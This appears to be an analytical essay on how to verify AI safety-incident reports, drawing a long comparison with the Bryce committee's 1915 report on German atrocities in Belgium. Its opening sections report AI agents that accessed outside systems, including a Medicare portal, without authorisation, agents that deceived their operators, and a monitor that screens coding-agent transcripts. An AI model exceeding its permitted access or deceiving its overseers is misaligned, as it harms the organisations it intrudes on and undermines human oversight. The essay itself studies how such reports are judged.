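# Verifying AI safety-incident reports: lessons from the Bryce committee and wartime atrocity claims

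## Why unverified incident reports are hard to act on

An AI incident report is an account, from inside or outside a company, of an AI system that caused harm, nearly caused harm, or acted against its developers' intentions. The company that built the system often has to respond before anyone has checked the account. Governments now want the same information. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes a US Senate hearing in September 2026 dominated by one case, in which OpenAI agents had accessed the company Hugging Face's systems without authorisation. One witness was Chris Painter, president of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. He said policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate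 on AI agent incidents*).

Suppose a customer tells a developer that its coding agent has copied files off the customer's network without permission. The developer hasn't seen the files, and the customer may have misread an ordinary backup. The developer has to choose whether to pause the agent, warn other customers, notify a regulator (perhaps with a legal deadline already running), or carry on while engineers investigate. It could err by believing a false report or by dismissing a true one.

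An extreme case of the first error occurred during the German invasion of Belgium in August 1914. German troops thought that francs-tireurs, civilians who fire on an invading army, were shooting at them. Civilians did virtually no shooting, according to *Atrocities*, the historian Alan Kramer's article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. The shots usually came from enemy soldiers hidden behind hedges or in houses. In the town of Dinant, troops under one captain killed 137 people. His later testimony to the Prussian war ministry showed that hearsay and an officer's word had been enough to condemn them. The false report was only part of the cause, since the soldiers knew that these particular people were innocent but held the townspeople guilty as a group.

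A true report can be dismissed without anyone deciding that it is false. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws largely on the Guardian's reporting, gives the dates that followed. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August and emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency concerned, on 10 September. Staff read the email the next day, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. OpenAI says it had meant to send a full account after finishing its investigation, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI therefore took about four weeks to report a real incident, and Services Australia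 took another twelve days to ask for details.

How much proof a developer should require depends on whether acting on a false report or ignoring a true one would do more harm. Suppose, for illustration, that needlessly pausing an agent loses one day of work and wrongly leaving it running loses thirty. Pausing is then the better choice whenever the chance that the report is true exceeds 1 in 31, or about 3 percent, so a developer can be justified in pausing an agent over a report that is probably false. Withdrawing the agent permanently or publicly blaming a supplier would require much stronger evidence.

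### The Bryce committee as a comparison

In December 1914 the British prime minister, H. H. Asquith, appointed the Committee on Alleged German Outrages to judge the evidence of German atrocities, including the killings in Belgium. Its chairman was Viscount Bryce, a historian and former ambassador to Washington. The committee questioned no witnesses. It worked from more than 1,200 written statements that examiners had taken from witnesses who were not under oath, and it did not publish the witnesses' names. In May 1915 the committee's report, *The Bryce Report*, declared it "proved" that German troops had carried out organised massacres of civilians. Tens of thousands of copies circulated through embassies and newsrooms, and History Ireland's *James Bryce and the politics of inhumanity* ranks the report among the most divisive documents of the war. The committee was right about its main charge.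 According to 1914-1918-online, the German army intentionally executed 5,521 civilians in Belgium and 906 in France between August and October 1914. But some of the most shocking stories in the report and its appendix were false, and readers in 1915 could not tell which.

The Bryce episode is useful because the main charge held up even though some of the stories were false. Someone who remembers only the false stories will learn to discount shocking reports, and would have been wrong about Belgium. Others may remember only that the main charge held up and conclude that a large enough collection of statements can be trusted as a whole, which would have meant believing the false stories too.

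Comparing a wartime committee to an AI company is an analysis, not an established finding in history or AI research, and the comparison has some obvious weak points. A developer often has a detailed record of what its model did, whereas the closest equivalent Bryce had was a set of diaries taken from dead German soldiers. A developer may also be able to switch off a model while it investigates, and the committee had no similar option. The comparison may hold for tracing a story to its source but fail for reading a log, so it needs to be tested separately at each step of verification.

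### Five terms for weighing evidence

The committee's own material supplies examples of the terms that any such check relies on.

*Testimony* is a statement offered as evidence that its contents are true. For example, one witness said that at about two o'clock on 4 August, near the station at Herve, German soldiers in a motor car fired at two young men who ran from them, and killed one.

*Hearsay* is a witness's report of what someone else said they saw. At Tremeloo an old woman kneeling by her husband's body told Belgian soldiers that the Germans had shot him as he tried to escape from the house. The soldiers could testify that they saw the woman and the body, but they had only her word about the shooting.

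*Corroboration* is support for a claim from evidence that does not depend on the claim's source. For example, a German soldier's diary describes troops near Liège shooting inhabitants who knelt and prayed. The diary supports Belgian accounts of killings in that district, and the soldier had no reason to help the Belgian case.

Two sources are *independent* if neither copied the other and they did not draw on a common source. The committee asserted that its witnesses were independent, saying they came from different places and had had "no communication with one another", and much of its case depended on that assertion.

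*Provenance* is the recorded path of a claim or document from its origin to the person reading it. British troops collected the diaries on the battlefield and sent them to headquarters in France. From there they went to the War Office, then to the Prisoners of War Information Bureau, then to the committee's secretaries. The committee could describe that path for the diaries, but it published nothing comparable for a story that had passed through several refugees before an examiner wrote it down.

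### Who reports incidents, and what a developer can check

Complaints come from users, business customers, and organisations whose systems an agent has touched. They remain important despite automated monitoring. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the cases. If a complaint gives a time and an account name, the developer can look up the session and read what the model produced, but only the complainant can see what happened afterwards on their own machines.

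A second reporter can fill such gaps. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a US database of aircraft collisions with wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports and added detail to another 7 percent, on incidents that other sources had also reported.

Journalists may base their stories on documents or insiders that the developer cannot identify. The developer can check each specific detail against its own records, but it usually cannot question the source. A story may also reach the developer secondhand. In *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026), a press release from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, the senator questions OpenAI's chief executive based on newspaper reporting.

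Retelling can also make one story look like several. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that turns press coverage into short AI-written entries on incidents. On 10 August 2026 it carried both *AI Models Cause Security Breaches, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (OECD, 2026) and *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (OECD, 2026). Both entries describe AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking outside organisations, and only the first adds Meta. Anyone who treated them as two confirmations would be counting much of the same news twice. Outsiders have little other evidence unless the company opens its records, which is why the Office of Representative Casar (2026) asked OpenAI to publish its logs of the Hugging Face incident.

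Red-team findings present nearly the opposite problem. They come from tests built to make a model misbehave, and the testers may be employees or outsiders. The testers know the instructions they gave and can run the test again, so there is rarely doubt that the behaviour occurred. It is harder to establish whether it would occur in ordinary use. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, reflects that difference. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the law counts a model's deception of its own developer as a "critical safety incident" only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

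Readers' ability to check such findings depends on their access to the evidence. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment that drew on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR published but had no editorial control over its report. Readers therefore have an outside judgement of the evidence but cannot see all of it.

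Reports from a developer's own staff include problems that employees disclose and those that the company's monitoring software flags for them. The developer can check these reports most thoroughly because it can read the full record and question the person who raised the alarm. LLMBase summarises OpenAI's account of a monitor for its internal coding agents, which reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of completion and passes possible problems to human reviewers. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate red-teaming, so reviewers first had to separate staged misbehaviour from real misbehaviour. OpenAI says that the monitor caught every interaction that employees had reported independently. This is encouraging, but it cannot reveal problems that both the employees and the monitor missed.

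Companies may also prefer not to write internal incident reports. McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a candid record of harm is what a plaintiff's lawyer would most like to find. Many companies instead collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues": complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws that never use the word "harm". An investigator who searches only for files labelled as incidents could miss them.

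Lastly, the source can be the model itself, in an answer to a question, a summary of a finished task, or its chain of thought (the reasoning text it produces before it answers or acts). A developer can check claims about actions against the transcript, which records the agent's inputs, actions and outputs. If an agent says it ran the tests, the transcript should contain the command. It has no such entry for checking a claim about why the agent did something. Developers have good reason to check what they can. Secureainow's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents overreached their tasks, deceived their operators, or both.

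### Four questions that need separate answers

An incident report usually contains at least four claims, though people often ask whether it is "true" as if it contained only one. The claims are that the event happened, that it happened as described, that it had a particular cause, and that it had a particular level of severity.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI and the Australian government agree that a model gained access to the portal but have differed on what it did there. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the government's position that the agent reached both public and non-public files. *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (Novaknown, 2026) adds that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model had also written files to an internal server. In late September that allegation was still under forensic investigation, and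 OpenAI's published account did not support it.

Bot Mutiny describes an email in which OpenAI told the agency that the model had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through its public reporting interface. This explains how the model got in, but not why a model researching healthcare costs went that far. As for how serious the event was, Albanese called it a "hack", while both sides said they had no evidence that the model had reached personal records. A developer that insisted on accepting or rejecting the whole report at once would either have waited for the forensic result before admitting anything or have accepted the disputed claim about file-writing along with the rest.

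Reporting forms already separate some of these questions. The frameworks that Sidhu and colleagues compare have separate fields for the timeline, the systems involved, the cause and the impact. The European Commission's draft template initially asks only for the likely cause and leaves the definitive one to a final report. That order seems right, because early explanations are easily overturned. The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that lawmakers had blamed a series of breaches on rogue agents before independent testers traced three of them to a single testing vendor. The breaches were still real, but a developer that had only retrained its model would not have addressed the vendor's part in them.

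In its first conclusion, the Bryce committee called the massacres "deliberate and systematically organised", asserting that the killings took place and explaining them in the same sentence. Villagers who had seen the bodies and the burnt houses could establish that the killings took place, but they were in a much worse position to know what orders the German officers had received, or why.

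## How the Bryce committee gathered and judged its evidence

The Bryce committee judged statements that other people had collected. By mid-September 1914 the Belgian government had published three reports on German war crimes, and British politicians and newspapers wanted a British inquiry. According to the Western Front Association's *The Truth About German Atrocities*, Asquith responded on 15 September by instructing Reginald McKenna, the Home Secretary, and Sir John Simon, the Attorney General, to investigate. The two ministers signed a minute listing precautions for collecting accurate evidence. The Home Office then gathered statements for three or four months before the committee existed.

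In Hansard (1915), the record of parliamentary debates, the Lord Chancellor explains how the evidence was gathered. The Public Prosecutor lent his staff, the Belgian Legation, the War Office and the War Refugees' Committee helped, and barristers volunteered to question the people who had come forward. Their work produced about 1,000 cases, and the government appointed the committee to sift them more closely.

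Asquith signed the committee's warrant on 15 December. Besides Bryce, the members were H. A. L. Fisher, a historian who ran the University of Sheffield; Harold Cox, a former MP who edited the *Edinburgh Review*; and the senior barristers Sir Frederick Pollock, Sir Edward Clarke and Sir Alfred Hopkinson. Another senior barrister, Sir Kenelm Digby, joined in January. The warrant asked them to "consider and advise" on evidence the government had already collected. Bryce asked whether he could interview witnesses and was told it would not be necessary.

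One of the committee's two secretaries, the barrister E. Grimwood Mears, had supervised much of the evidence gathering. The members said that without their secretaries' detailed knowledge of the evidence, the work would have taken six months instead of three. But Mears helped guide the members through statements he had helped to produce, which made it harder for him to notice faults in how the examiners had worked.

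### What the examiners could catch

The Committee on Alleged German Outrages (1915) described the examiners' methods in the introduction to its report. Witnesses were living all over the United Kingdom, so the Home Office needed many examiners, all with legal experience. It told them not to "lead" witnesses. A leading question such as "Did the soldiers cut off her hands?" suggests an answer, while "What did you see?" does not. This rule reduced the risk that an examiner would plant a story, but not the risk that a witness would repeat one heard from other refugees on the way to England.

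The examiners also had instructions to cross-examine witnesses, but only as far as the testimony gave them material. In a trial, the opposing barrister can confront a witness with documents and the other side's version of events. A Home Office examiner usually had only what the witness had just told him. He could catch a witness who contradicted himself or claimed to have been in two villages at once, but he had little chance of detecting a consistent false account of a town that he, the examiner, had never visited.

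The examiners had no power to administer an oath. They told each witness that giving evidence was a serious matter, and the witness signed the statement in front of them. The lack of an oath, which critics later emphasized, may have mattered less than they thought. An oath deters lying mainly when a liar can be prosecuted for perjury, and most of the statements in the German government's own report accusing Belgian civilians were sworn.

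Many examiners added notes on a witness's intelligence and manner, and the committee rejected every deposition with an unfavourable note. It was also impressed by how little passion or vindictiveness the Belgians had shown. Such notes can help identify a nervous liar or an obviously overwrought witness, but they are much less useful for identifying a calm witness who sincerely believes something false.

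J. H. Morgan, a law professor who collected soldiers' statements for the committee, came across a sincere witness who may have been mistaken. In *German Atrocities*, Morgan (1916) describes a soldier from a Highland regiment who was in hospital with a wounded Prussian. The soldier swore that he had seen the Prussian bayonet a wounded British soldier, and tried to attack him. Morgan did not doubt the soldier's sincerity, but he thought one Prussian guardsman looked very like another, and nobody else could confirm the identification, so the matter went no further. The soldier's demeanour would have convinced any examiner, so only the demand for corroboration protected a man who may have been innocent.

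### How the committee sifted the statements

The committee then sifted the evidence itself, leaving out stories that seemed "too exceptional" to accept from a single witness and stories with too little support from similar evidence. It said it had dropped many depositions that were probably true. This was a sensible rule, and if the members had followed it strictly, it might have removed much of what later embarrassed them.

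The committee allowed an examiner's impression of a witness to outweigh the improbability of what the witness said. Members asked the examiners especially about the most shocking incidents. They excluded the evidence if the examiner had doubts, and admitted it if he said that the witness had seemed truthful and that he himself believed the story. The members acknowledged that this was why their appendix included several cases they would otherwise have thought "scarcely credible".

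The examiners were also becoming easier to convince. They told the committee that they had begun as sceptics and that the witnesses had won them over. Someone who has heard a hundred accounts of murdered villagers will probably find the next one easier to believe. An examiner's confidence in a startling story therefore came partly from the other stories he had heard, yet the committee treated that confidence as an extra reason to accept the story. An AI company's safety team could make the same mistake if it relied on support staff to judge which complaints sounded genuine after those staff had spent a week hearing about the same rumoured failure.

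The Bryce committee, formally the Committee on Alleged German Outrages, accepted a story from Haecht that a child of two or three had been found nailed to a farmhouse door by its hands and feet. The committee called the crime almost incredible but felt "bound to accept" the evidence.

### The hearsay rule and its exceptions

Courts distrust hearsay because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the original statement. The committee said that it rejected hearsay too, except when it happened to confirm something a direct witness had already described, or when it offered a natural explanation for facts that were otherwise incomplete or puzzling.

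In the committee's own example, which resembles the Tremeloo case, a witness finds a man's body on a doorstep, and bystanders whom the examiner cannot reach tell the witness how the man died. The committee wrote that it had "no hesitation" in considering such evidence.

The rule could therefore stop an unsupported rumour, but it was weak against a false explanation of a real death. This was a large gap in a war zone, where a civilian found dead in a village street might have been murdered or caught in crossfire. The accusation against the German army depended on which it was.

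Morgan applied a stricter standard to one of the best-known stories of the war. In May 1915 many people in Britain heard that Germans had crucified two Canadian soldiers. Morgan and a staff officer went to the Canadian headquarters near Ypres and cross-examined wounded Canadians on their way back to base. The troops commonly believed the story, but the two men found no one who had seen it happen. They never issued a report, although Morgan thought that the story might be true and that the eyewitnesses might have died. Under its exceptions, the committee might have admitted the troops' hearsay if one soldier had seen a body with pierced hands.

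The committee also cut passages that were "merely hearsay" from the depositions it printed, presumably to give readers only the solid evidence. But those passages could have shown readers how a witness came to believe things. A witness who repeats several rumours as fact before describing what he saw himself is less convincing than he seems once the rumours are cut. The committee was more careful with evidence in the Germans' favour, and said it had printed in full any statement tending to clear them.

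### Missing names and a promise about the originals

Many of the Belgians feared that publishing their statements would endanger friends and relatives in occupied Belgium. The examiners had to promise them absolutely that their names would stay secret, and the Belgian government had asked for the same protection. This was a good reason to leave Belgian names out of a published report. The need to keep the British soldiers anonymous is less clear, and there was no apparent reason for it according to History News Network's *The Historian Who Sold Out*, an essay very hostile to Bryce.

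The committee had the witnesses' names, because the government gave it copies of the depositions that included them. References in the margins of its report showed which deposition supported which statement. A reader could trace a claim to its deposition if the committee had printed that one in the appendix. But the printed depositions omitted the names, so readers could not check whether a witness had been in the town on the day in question, or whether two witnesses were brothers.

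For that kind of check, the committee promised that the originals would stay at the Home Office and be available for reference after the war. The Home Office failed to keep them safe, but even if it had succeeded, the promise would not have helped anyone deciding what to believe in 1915, including American readers making up their minds about Germany, because the evidence was unavailable at the time. A developer asks for much the same trust when it publishes a summary of an incident and offers to release its logs once the matter is closed.

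### Why the committee valued the German diaries

The committee printed extracts from 37 of the diaries taken from dead German soldiers. It considered the diaries in one respect its "most weighty" evidence, because they came from the enemy.

The diary mentioned earlier, which describes troops shooting inhabitants who knelt and prayed, shows how useful this could be. The soldier crossed the frontier on 15 August 1914 and almost immediately saw burnt houses and people who had been shot. The next day he recorded the burning of the village of Barchon. At the town of Wandre, he wrote, the troops spared the houses but searched them and found a collection of weapons in one. The shooting followed this search. The diary supports the Belgian accounts, but it also includes a detail that a German officer might have cited as a justification and that a forger working for the Belgians would probably have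 left out.

Readers could also check the diaries more thoroughly than the depositions. The committee printed the German text beside the English translation, with photographs of some of the more important entries, so anyone who read German could look for mistranslations. Readers still had to take the committee's word that the diaries were genuine.

The diaries mostly supported the depositions only in a general way. The committee wrote that they recorded incidents "just such as those" that the Belgians had described, which is weaker evidence than a record of the same incidents. An entry about Wandre makes it more believable that German troops were shooting civilians elsewhere around Liège, but it does very little to confirm the story of the child at Haecht. The diaries also can't show how common the killings were unless we know how many other diaries recorded no killings.

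### The argument from agreement

The committee's main argument for its findings was that the witnesses agreed. The members said they had begun by doubting whether they would reach any positive result. One witness might be exaggerating, another deluded, and a third wrong about some details. But they kept finding that people from different places, questioned by different lawyers on different dates, described similar events. Once they had hundreds of depositions that agreed, they thought the "broad facts" were beyond question.

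The committee treated what the witnesses' accounts had in common as more likely to be true. This is reasonable when witnesses make mistakes independently, because their mistakes will usually differ. But the committee had not asked any of the witnesses whom they had talked to or what they had read, so it could not know that their mistakes were independent. Many of the stories had already appeared in newspapers or in the Belgian government's reports.

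Even if every witness had been independent, the argument would support only what they agreed on. Suppose 300 people say soldiers shot villagers, and one of them adds that a soldier nailed a child to a door. The nailing still has only one witness. The committee seemed to recognise this when it limited its claim to broad facts. It was less careful when it insisted that the evidence could be valued only by reading it "as a whole", because that encouraged readers to believe weakly supported stories on the strength of well-supported ones.

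Refugees' statements, soldiers' diaries and, in effect, the German government's own position all supported the main charge, that the German army had shot many civilians. Citizens of neutral countries who had visited Belgium that winter reported that the German authorities did not deny killing large numbers of civilians. The German government defended the killings as retaliation for attacks on its troops. The worst stories of mutilation had little support apart from the depositions.

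The committee also argued that the killings followed a plan. Most of the organised outrages took place between 4 and 30 August, along a rough Y on the map that joined the frontier to Liège, Charleroi and Malines. The killing in each place had started and stopped at fixed dates, and some officers had said they were obeying orders. The committee ruled out indiscipline because the German army was famously strict. It ruled out natural cruelty on the grounds that German peasants were as kindly as any in Europe and nobody had proved similar charges in the war of 1870. The outrages also seemed too widespread and uniform to be random outbursts. The committee concluded that the army had set out to terrorise the population, and that talk of civilian snipers was a "pretext".

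The committee did not seriously consider that the soldiers might have believed in the snipers, a belief that Kramer's account of the invasion describes. A false belief that spread through the whole army could also have produced similar killings in many towns.

### Harold Cox's threat to resign

By the beginning of March 1915, one member of the committee, Harold Cox, had doubts about some of the depositions and about how little investigating the committee was doing. He wanted to re-interview some of the witnesses and threatened to resign if the other members refused.

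Bryce persuaded Cox that this would not be practical but gave way on other points, and Cox stayed on the committee. Bryce agreed to rewrite the preface to explain more clearly that the committee was only evaluating statements that others had submitted. He let Cox reject any deposition he found suspect. He also agreed that the committee would question the barristers and others who had taken the statements, which Cox had called the very least it ought to do.

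These were improvements, especially the clearer preface, from which careful readers could see what the committee had not done. But questioning the examiners was a poor substitute for questioning the witnesses. Cox had asked for it as a precaution, yet in the finished report the committee used the examiners' answers to justify printing some of its least credible stories.

The committee was short of time, but re-interviewing the thirty or so witnesses who told the most extraordinary stories would have been a modest request. The Lord Chancellor told the Lords on 2 March that the committee hoped to report by the end of the month, and according to Hansard, peers were asking again on 27 April when to expect the report. Going back to all 1,200 witnesses would have taken months. But Cox had asked to see only some of them, and the Belgian witnesses were refugees in Britain whose names the committee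 had.

The Bodleian Libraries' *Correspondence and papers concerning the Committee on alleged German outrages* fill 150 leaves for the period up to March 1915 alone. History News Network reports that the surviving correspondence shows severe doubts about the stories of rape and mutilation. One of the secretaries had received numerous English addresses for Belgian women who were supposedly pregnant after being raped by German soldiers, but he could not trace a single case. Visiting an address can show that a story is wrong in a way that a note on a witness's demeanour cannot. His failure to find the women does not show that no rapes took place, however, since a woman in that position might well have avoided an official who came looking for her.

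The historian Trevor Wilson, in a study of the inquiry published in 1979, suggested that the committee kept such stories because its members were afraid of the effect of leaving them out. If they rejected the sensational accusations, the public might also begin to doubt the more ordinary killings, which had really happened. In the Lords debate of 2 March, a peer had argued almost the opposite, saying that every story found to be invented cast doubt on the true ones, and that this was a reason to investigate them all. The peer's advice was better if anyone was going to check the stories later, because keeping them was safer only while nobody could check.

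Several points in the committee's defence seem fair. Belgium was under occupation, so the committee could not send anyone to look for graves or speak to neighbours, though this does not explain why it never spoke to witnesses living in Britain. Its terms of appointment limited it to the evidence already available, and it did reject many statements. The historian Russell Wallis, drawing on Wilson and other scholars, argues that the inquiry was not the overt propaganda operation some writers have described, and that the evidence genuinely shocked its liberal members.

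### Publication and reception

The government published the report on 12 May 1915, only days after a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, as the Willa Cather Foundation's *The Bryce Committee* points out. There is no evidence for critics' later suspicion that officials rushed it out to take advantage of the public anger. The report was 61 pages long, and the depositions filled another 320 pages in a separate volume of appendices. Most people would have learned of the findings through a newspaper summary of one or the other.

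Wellington House, the British government's war propaganda bureau, shipped 41,000 copies of the committee's report to the United States. The *New York Times* ran a headline saying that German atrocities "are proved", and said the committee had made further dispute impossible. On 27 May the bureau's agents in America told London that even newspapers hostile to the Allies were not questioning the facts, which they attributed to Bryce's prestige. Charles Masterman, who ran Wellington House, told Bryce that the report had "swept America".

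Bryce was an almost ideal person to persuade Americans. He had been a popular ambassador in Washington, had written a standard work on American government, and was a friend of President Woodrow Wilson. He also had no obvious grudge against Germany. He had studied at Heidelberg, held honorary doctorates from two German universities, and said he had hoped to clear the German army of the charges. According to History Ireland, he had campaigned against atrocities since 1876, when he took up the cause of Bulgarians under Ottoman rule.

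Many readers therefore trusted the report because they trusted its signatories. The *Wanganui Chronicle*, a New Zealand newspaper, said in July that the credibility of such a body depended on its judicial character and on the precautions taken in collecting the evidence. It was sure that nobody who read the report would doubt either. Morgan wrote in 1916 that the signatories' known integrity had helped to carry "instant conviction" to honest minds. Bryce's integrity is a good reason to think that he was not lying, but a much weaker reason to think that a refugee he had never met was not mistaken.

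The few people who publicly doubted the report were hurt by their own reputations. Roger Casement, a former British consul, had worked with Bryce a few years earlier to expose rubber companies' abuse of Indigenous people in the Amazon. In 1915 he attacked the report in an essay called "The Far Extended Baleful Power of the Lie", accusing Bryce of betraying his principles as a historian. But Casement was by then seeking German support for Irish independence, and most people dismissed him as biased. They had reason to be wary of him, but his allegiance had no bearing on whether the committee should have interviewed its witnesses.

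The American lawyer Clarence Darrow tried to test the stories. According to History News Network, he went to France later in 1915 and could not find an eyewitness to confirm any of them. He then offered $1,000 to anyone who could produce a Belgian or French boy whose hands had been cut off by a German soldier, and nobody claimed the money. The offer was a good test of that story, because a boy who had survived such an injury would have been easy to identify and his family would have had strong reason to come forward. But it did not test the accounts of massacres, and Darrow could not investigate most of those in person because they had happened in Belgium, behind the German lines.

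## What later checks found in the Bryce report

No government ever reopened the Bryce committee's inquiry, although critics after the war often said that later investigations had disproved its report. The most useful checks are by two American historians, James Morgan Read in 1941 and Jeff Lipkes in 2007. Both had to work from the evidence the committee had published, which used only about 500 of its 1,200 depositions, so neither could judge the rest.

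### Read's comparison of three towns

Read's book, *Atrocity Propaganda, 1914–1919*, belongs with the interwar sceptical literature, but he was more careful than most other sceptics. He took the testimony of the Bryce committee's witnesses about three Belgian towns, Malines (now usually called Mechelen), Elewijt and Aalst, and compared it with the testimony that a Belgian commission of inquiry published in the early 1920s. The Germans had left by then, so the commission could question people who still lived in these places.

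Some of the Bryce witnesses' allegations about Malines and Elewijt looked dubious. But the Belgian commission's witnesses confirmed almost everything in the 14 Bryce depositions about Aalst, and most of the slashings, stabbings and burnings described in those depositions probably happened. Anyone who rejected every story about stabbing because the stories of bayoneted babies were false would have been wrong about Aalst.

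Three towns are a small sample, and the commission belonged to a government with an interest in the result. A refugee who went home to Aalst after the war could also have told both inquiries the same story. But Read was not trying to defend the Bryce report, so the result for Aalst is more persuasive than it would be from one of the report's admirers.

### Lipkes's scores for soldiers and civilians

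In his book *Rehearsals*, Lipkes checked more of the evidence. He scored the printed depositions from 1 ("probably a legend or invention") to 5 ("very likely") on how plausible they were in light of other sources. He then compared soldiers' statements with civilians'.

| Place | Depositions | Share from soldiers | Civilians' average | Soldiers' average | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
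| Liège and villages to its east | 35 | 17% | 4.14 | 2.16 | 3.8 |
| Valleys of the Meuse and Sambre | 30 | 17% | 4.04 | 2.4 | 3.77 |
| Aarschot | 38 | 32% | 4.73 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Hofstade | 55 | 85% | – | – | 2.11 |

Civilians scored about two points higher than soldiers in all three places where the two can be compared. The Committee on Alleged German Outrages noted that most of its Belgian witnesses were civilians, so the soldiers' lower scores did limited damage to the evidence as a whole. They did much more damage in the area between Aarschot, Malines, Vilvoorde and Louvain, where soldiers supplied most of the testimony and Lipkes found the most dubious depositions.

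The small town of Hofstade was an extreme case, with soldiers giving about 47 of its 55 depositions. If the eight or so civilians scored around 4, as civilians did elsewhere, the soldiers must have averaged about 1.8, which is worse than soldiers did in the other places. So the high proportion of soldiers probably doesn't fully explain Hofstade's low average. Perhaps particular rumours had spread among the troops who fought there.

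The general gap has a fairly simple explanation. A townsman describing his own street had often watched the events and knew the victims. A soldier passing through could see a body but usually had to ask someone else how the person had died, as the soldiers at Tremeloo did. He also spent his days among hundreds of men swapping stories about an enemy they had just been fighting. Lipkes's scores are consistent with this explanation but aren't a test of it.

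Turning this pattern into a rule would also be a mistake. If the committee had thrown out every soldier's statement, it would have lost some true evidence and kept one of the two stories that critics of the report returned to most often. In that story, two civilians in Malines said they had seen a German soldier spear a child on his bayonet as he marched past. The other story came from a Belgian soldier, who said he had witnessed a mass rape in the centre of Liège.

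The scores are Lipkes's own judgement, and another historian might have given different ones. He presumably knew which witnesses were soldiers when he scored them, so any distrust of soldiers could have lowered their marks. Judging by his percentages, he scored only six soldiers around Liège, five in the Meuse and Sambre valleys, and twelve in Aarschot. He wrote the book largely from the victims' point of view, without using German sources, and he may have been inclined to believe civilians. But he also thought the German army had terrorised Belgium deliberately, and many of the stories he marked down would have supported that view.

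The committee's examiners had focused on whether a witness seemed honest. Lipkes's results suggest that they should have paid more attention to whether the witness had been in a position to know. A developer could similarly sort complaints about an AI agent, separating users who watched it delete files from users who later found files missing.

### Killings the committee missed

The committee also recorded far fewer deaths than there were. In Aarschot the Germans killed 169 civilians, but the committee recorded ten deaths. In Dinant they killed 674 people. The committee gave no total for the town, but the separate figures in its report add up to 410. In Tamines they killed 383, and the committee's account of that massacre consisted of one witness who had seen the public square "littered with corpses".

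The Bryce report printed 55 depositions from Hofstade, a town where the Germans murdered fewer than ten people. Anyone who judged the scale of the killing by the amount of testimony would have thought Hofstade was one of the worst places in Belgium.

Both errors came partly from the choice of witnesses. The examiners took statements from people who had reached Britain or from soldiers they could find in France. Most refugees from French-speaking Belgium had fled to France instead, so the committee had few witnesses from Dinant, Tamines or Andenne and very little evidence about the massacres there, which were among the largest. Soldiers who had been at Hofstade were evidently much easier to find, so the committee had a great deal of weak evidence about a small number of murders.

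This does not explain Aarschot, where the committee had 26 civilian witnesses whose accounts agreed well with other evidence. The problem was probably that witnesses could accurately describe the deaths they saw without knowing how many other people died. A reliable total would have required burial records or a list of missing residents, which the committee could not get from behind German lines.

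The committee exaggerated the cruelty of some individual crimes but greatly underestimated the number of people killed in several towns. A reader who suspected exaggeration and halved its figures for Dinant would have been further from the truth. Complaints to an AI company can also undercount incidents, because organisations do not report intrusions they have not noticed. Services Australia apparently did not know about the intrusion into its Medicare portal until it read OpenAI's email.

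### What happened to the original depositions

The obvious way to settle doubts about the printed statements was to check the originals, which the committee had promised to keep at the Home Office. History Ireland states that they "have never come to light". History News Network reports that officials told historians the files had mysteriously disappeared, and calls this a "blatant evasion".

Lipkes gives a more detailed account. When Read asked to see the depositions in 1939, embarrassed officials told him they had lost them. The depositions were found on 13 August 1942 and later destroyed, most likely by a German rocket. This version is more convincing because it dates the rediscovery and explains the other accounts, since a historian who asked before 1942 or after the war would have learned only that there was nothing to see. If a rocket did destroy the papers, they were available for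 less than three years, during another war.

Nobody has produced evidence that officials hid the depositions from Read or destroyed them on purpose. The committee's papers in the National Archives still include lists of names that let historians identify most of the witnesses. If the committee had invented witnesses, it would have had reason to destroy those lists first. But the names cannot replace the original statements, which contained the hearsay that the committee cut before printing.

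Critics between the wars took the loss of the files as a sign of bad faith. According to History News Network, it prompted most historians to dismiss 99 percent of the atrocities in the report as fabrications. The loss did not justify that conclusion, because government offices lose papers for ordinary reasons and the Home Office could have mislaid true statements as easily as false ones. Historians had good reason to stop relying on stories that only the lost papers could confirm, but they still had the German diaries, the findings of the Belgian commission and thousands of graves.

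### Why opinion turned against the report

British opinion about German atrocities had begun to change well before Read asked for the files. Wallis (2010), in *The Vagaries of British Compassion*, traces part of the change to Britain's own violence. In the December 1918 election, the government promised to punish those responsible for atrocities. Four months later, at Amritsar in India, troops under Brigadier-General Reginald Dyer fired on an unarmed crowd and killed 379 people by the official count. The Indian members of the official inquiry compared Dyer's actions with German "frightfulness" in Belgium and France.

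That comparison assumed that the German killings had happened. But it and the British reprisals in Ireland made it harder for the British to see atrocities as something only Germans committed. Many in Britain also came to think that the Treaty of Versailles had treated Germany unjustly. By 1922 the writer Norman Angell was complaining that the British press had distorted German atrocities, and by the end of the decade most war novels showed English and German soldiers suffering the same misfortunes. These changes in sympathy were understandable, but none of them involved new evidence about what had happened in Dinant or Aarschot.

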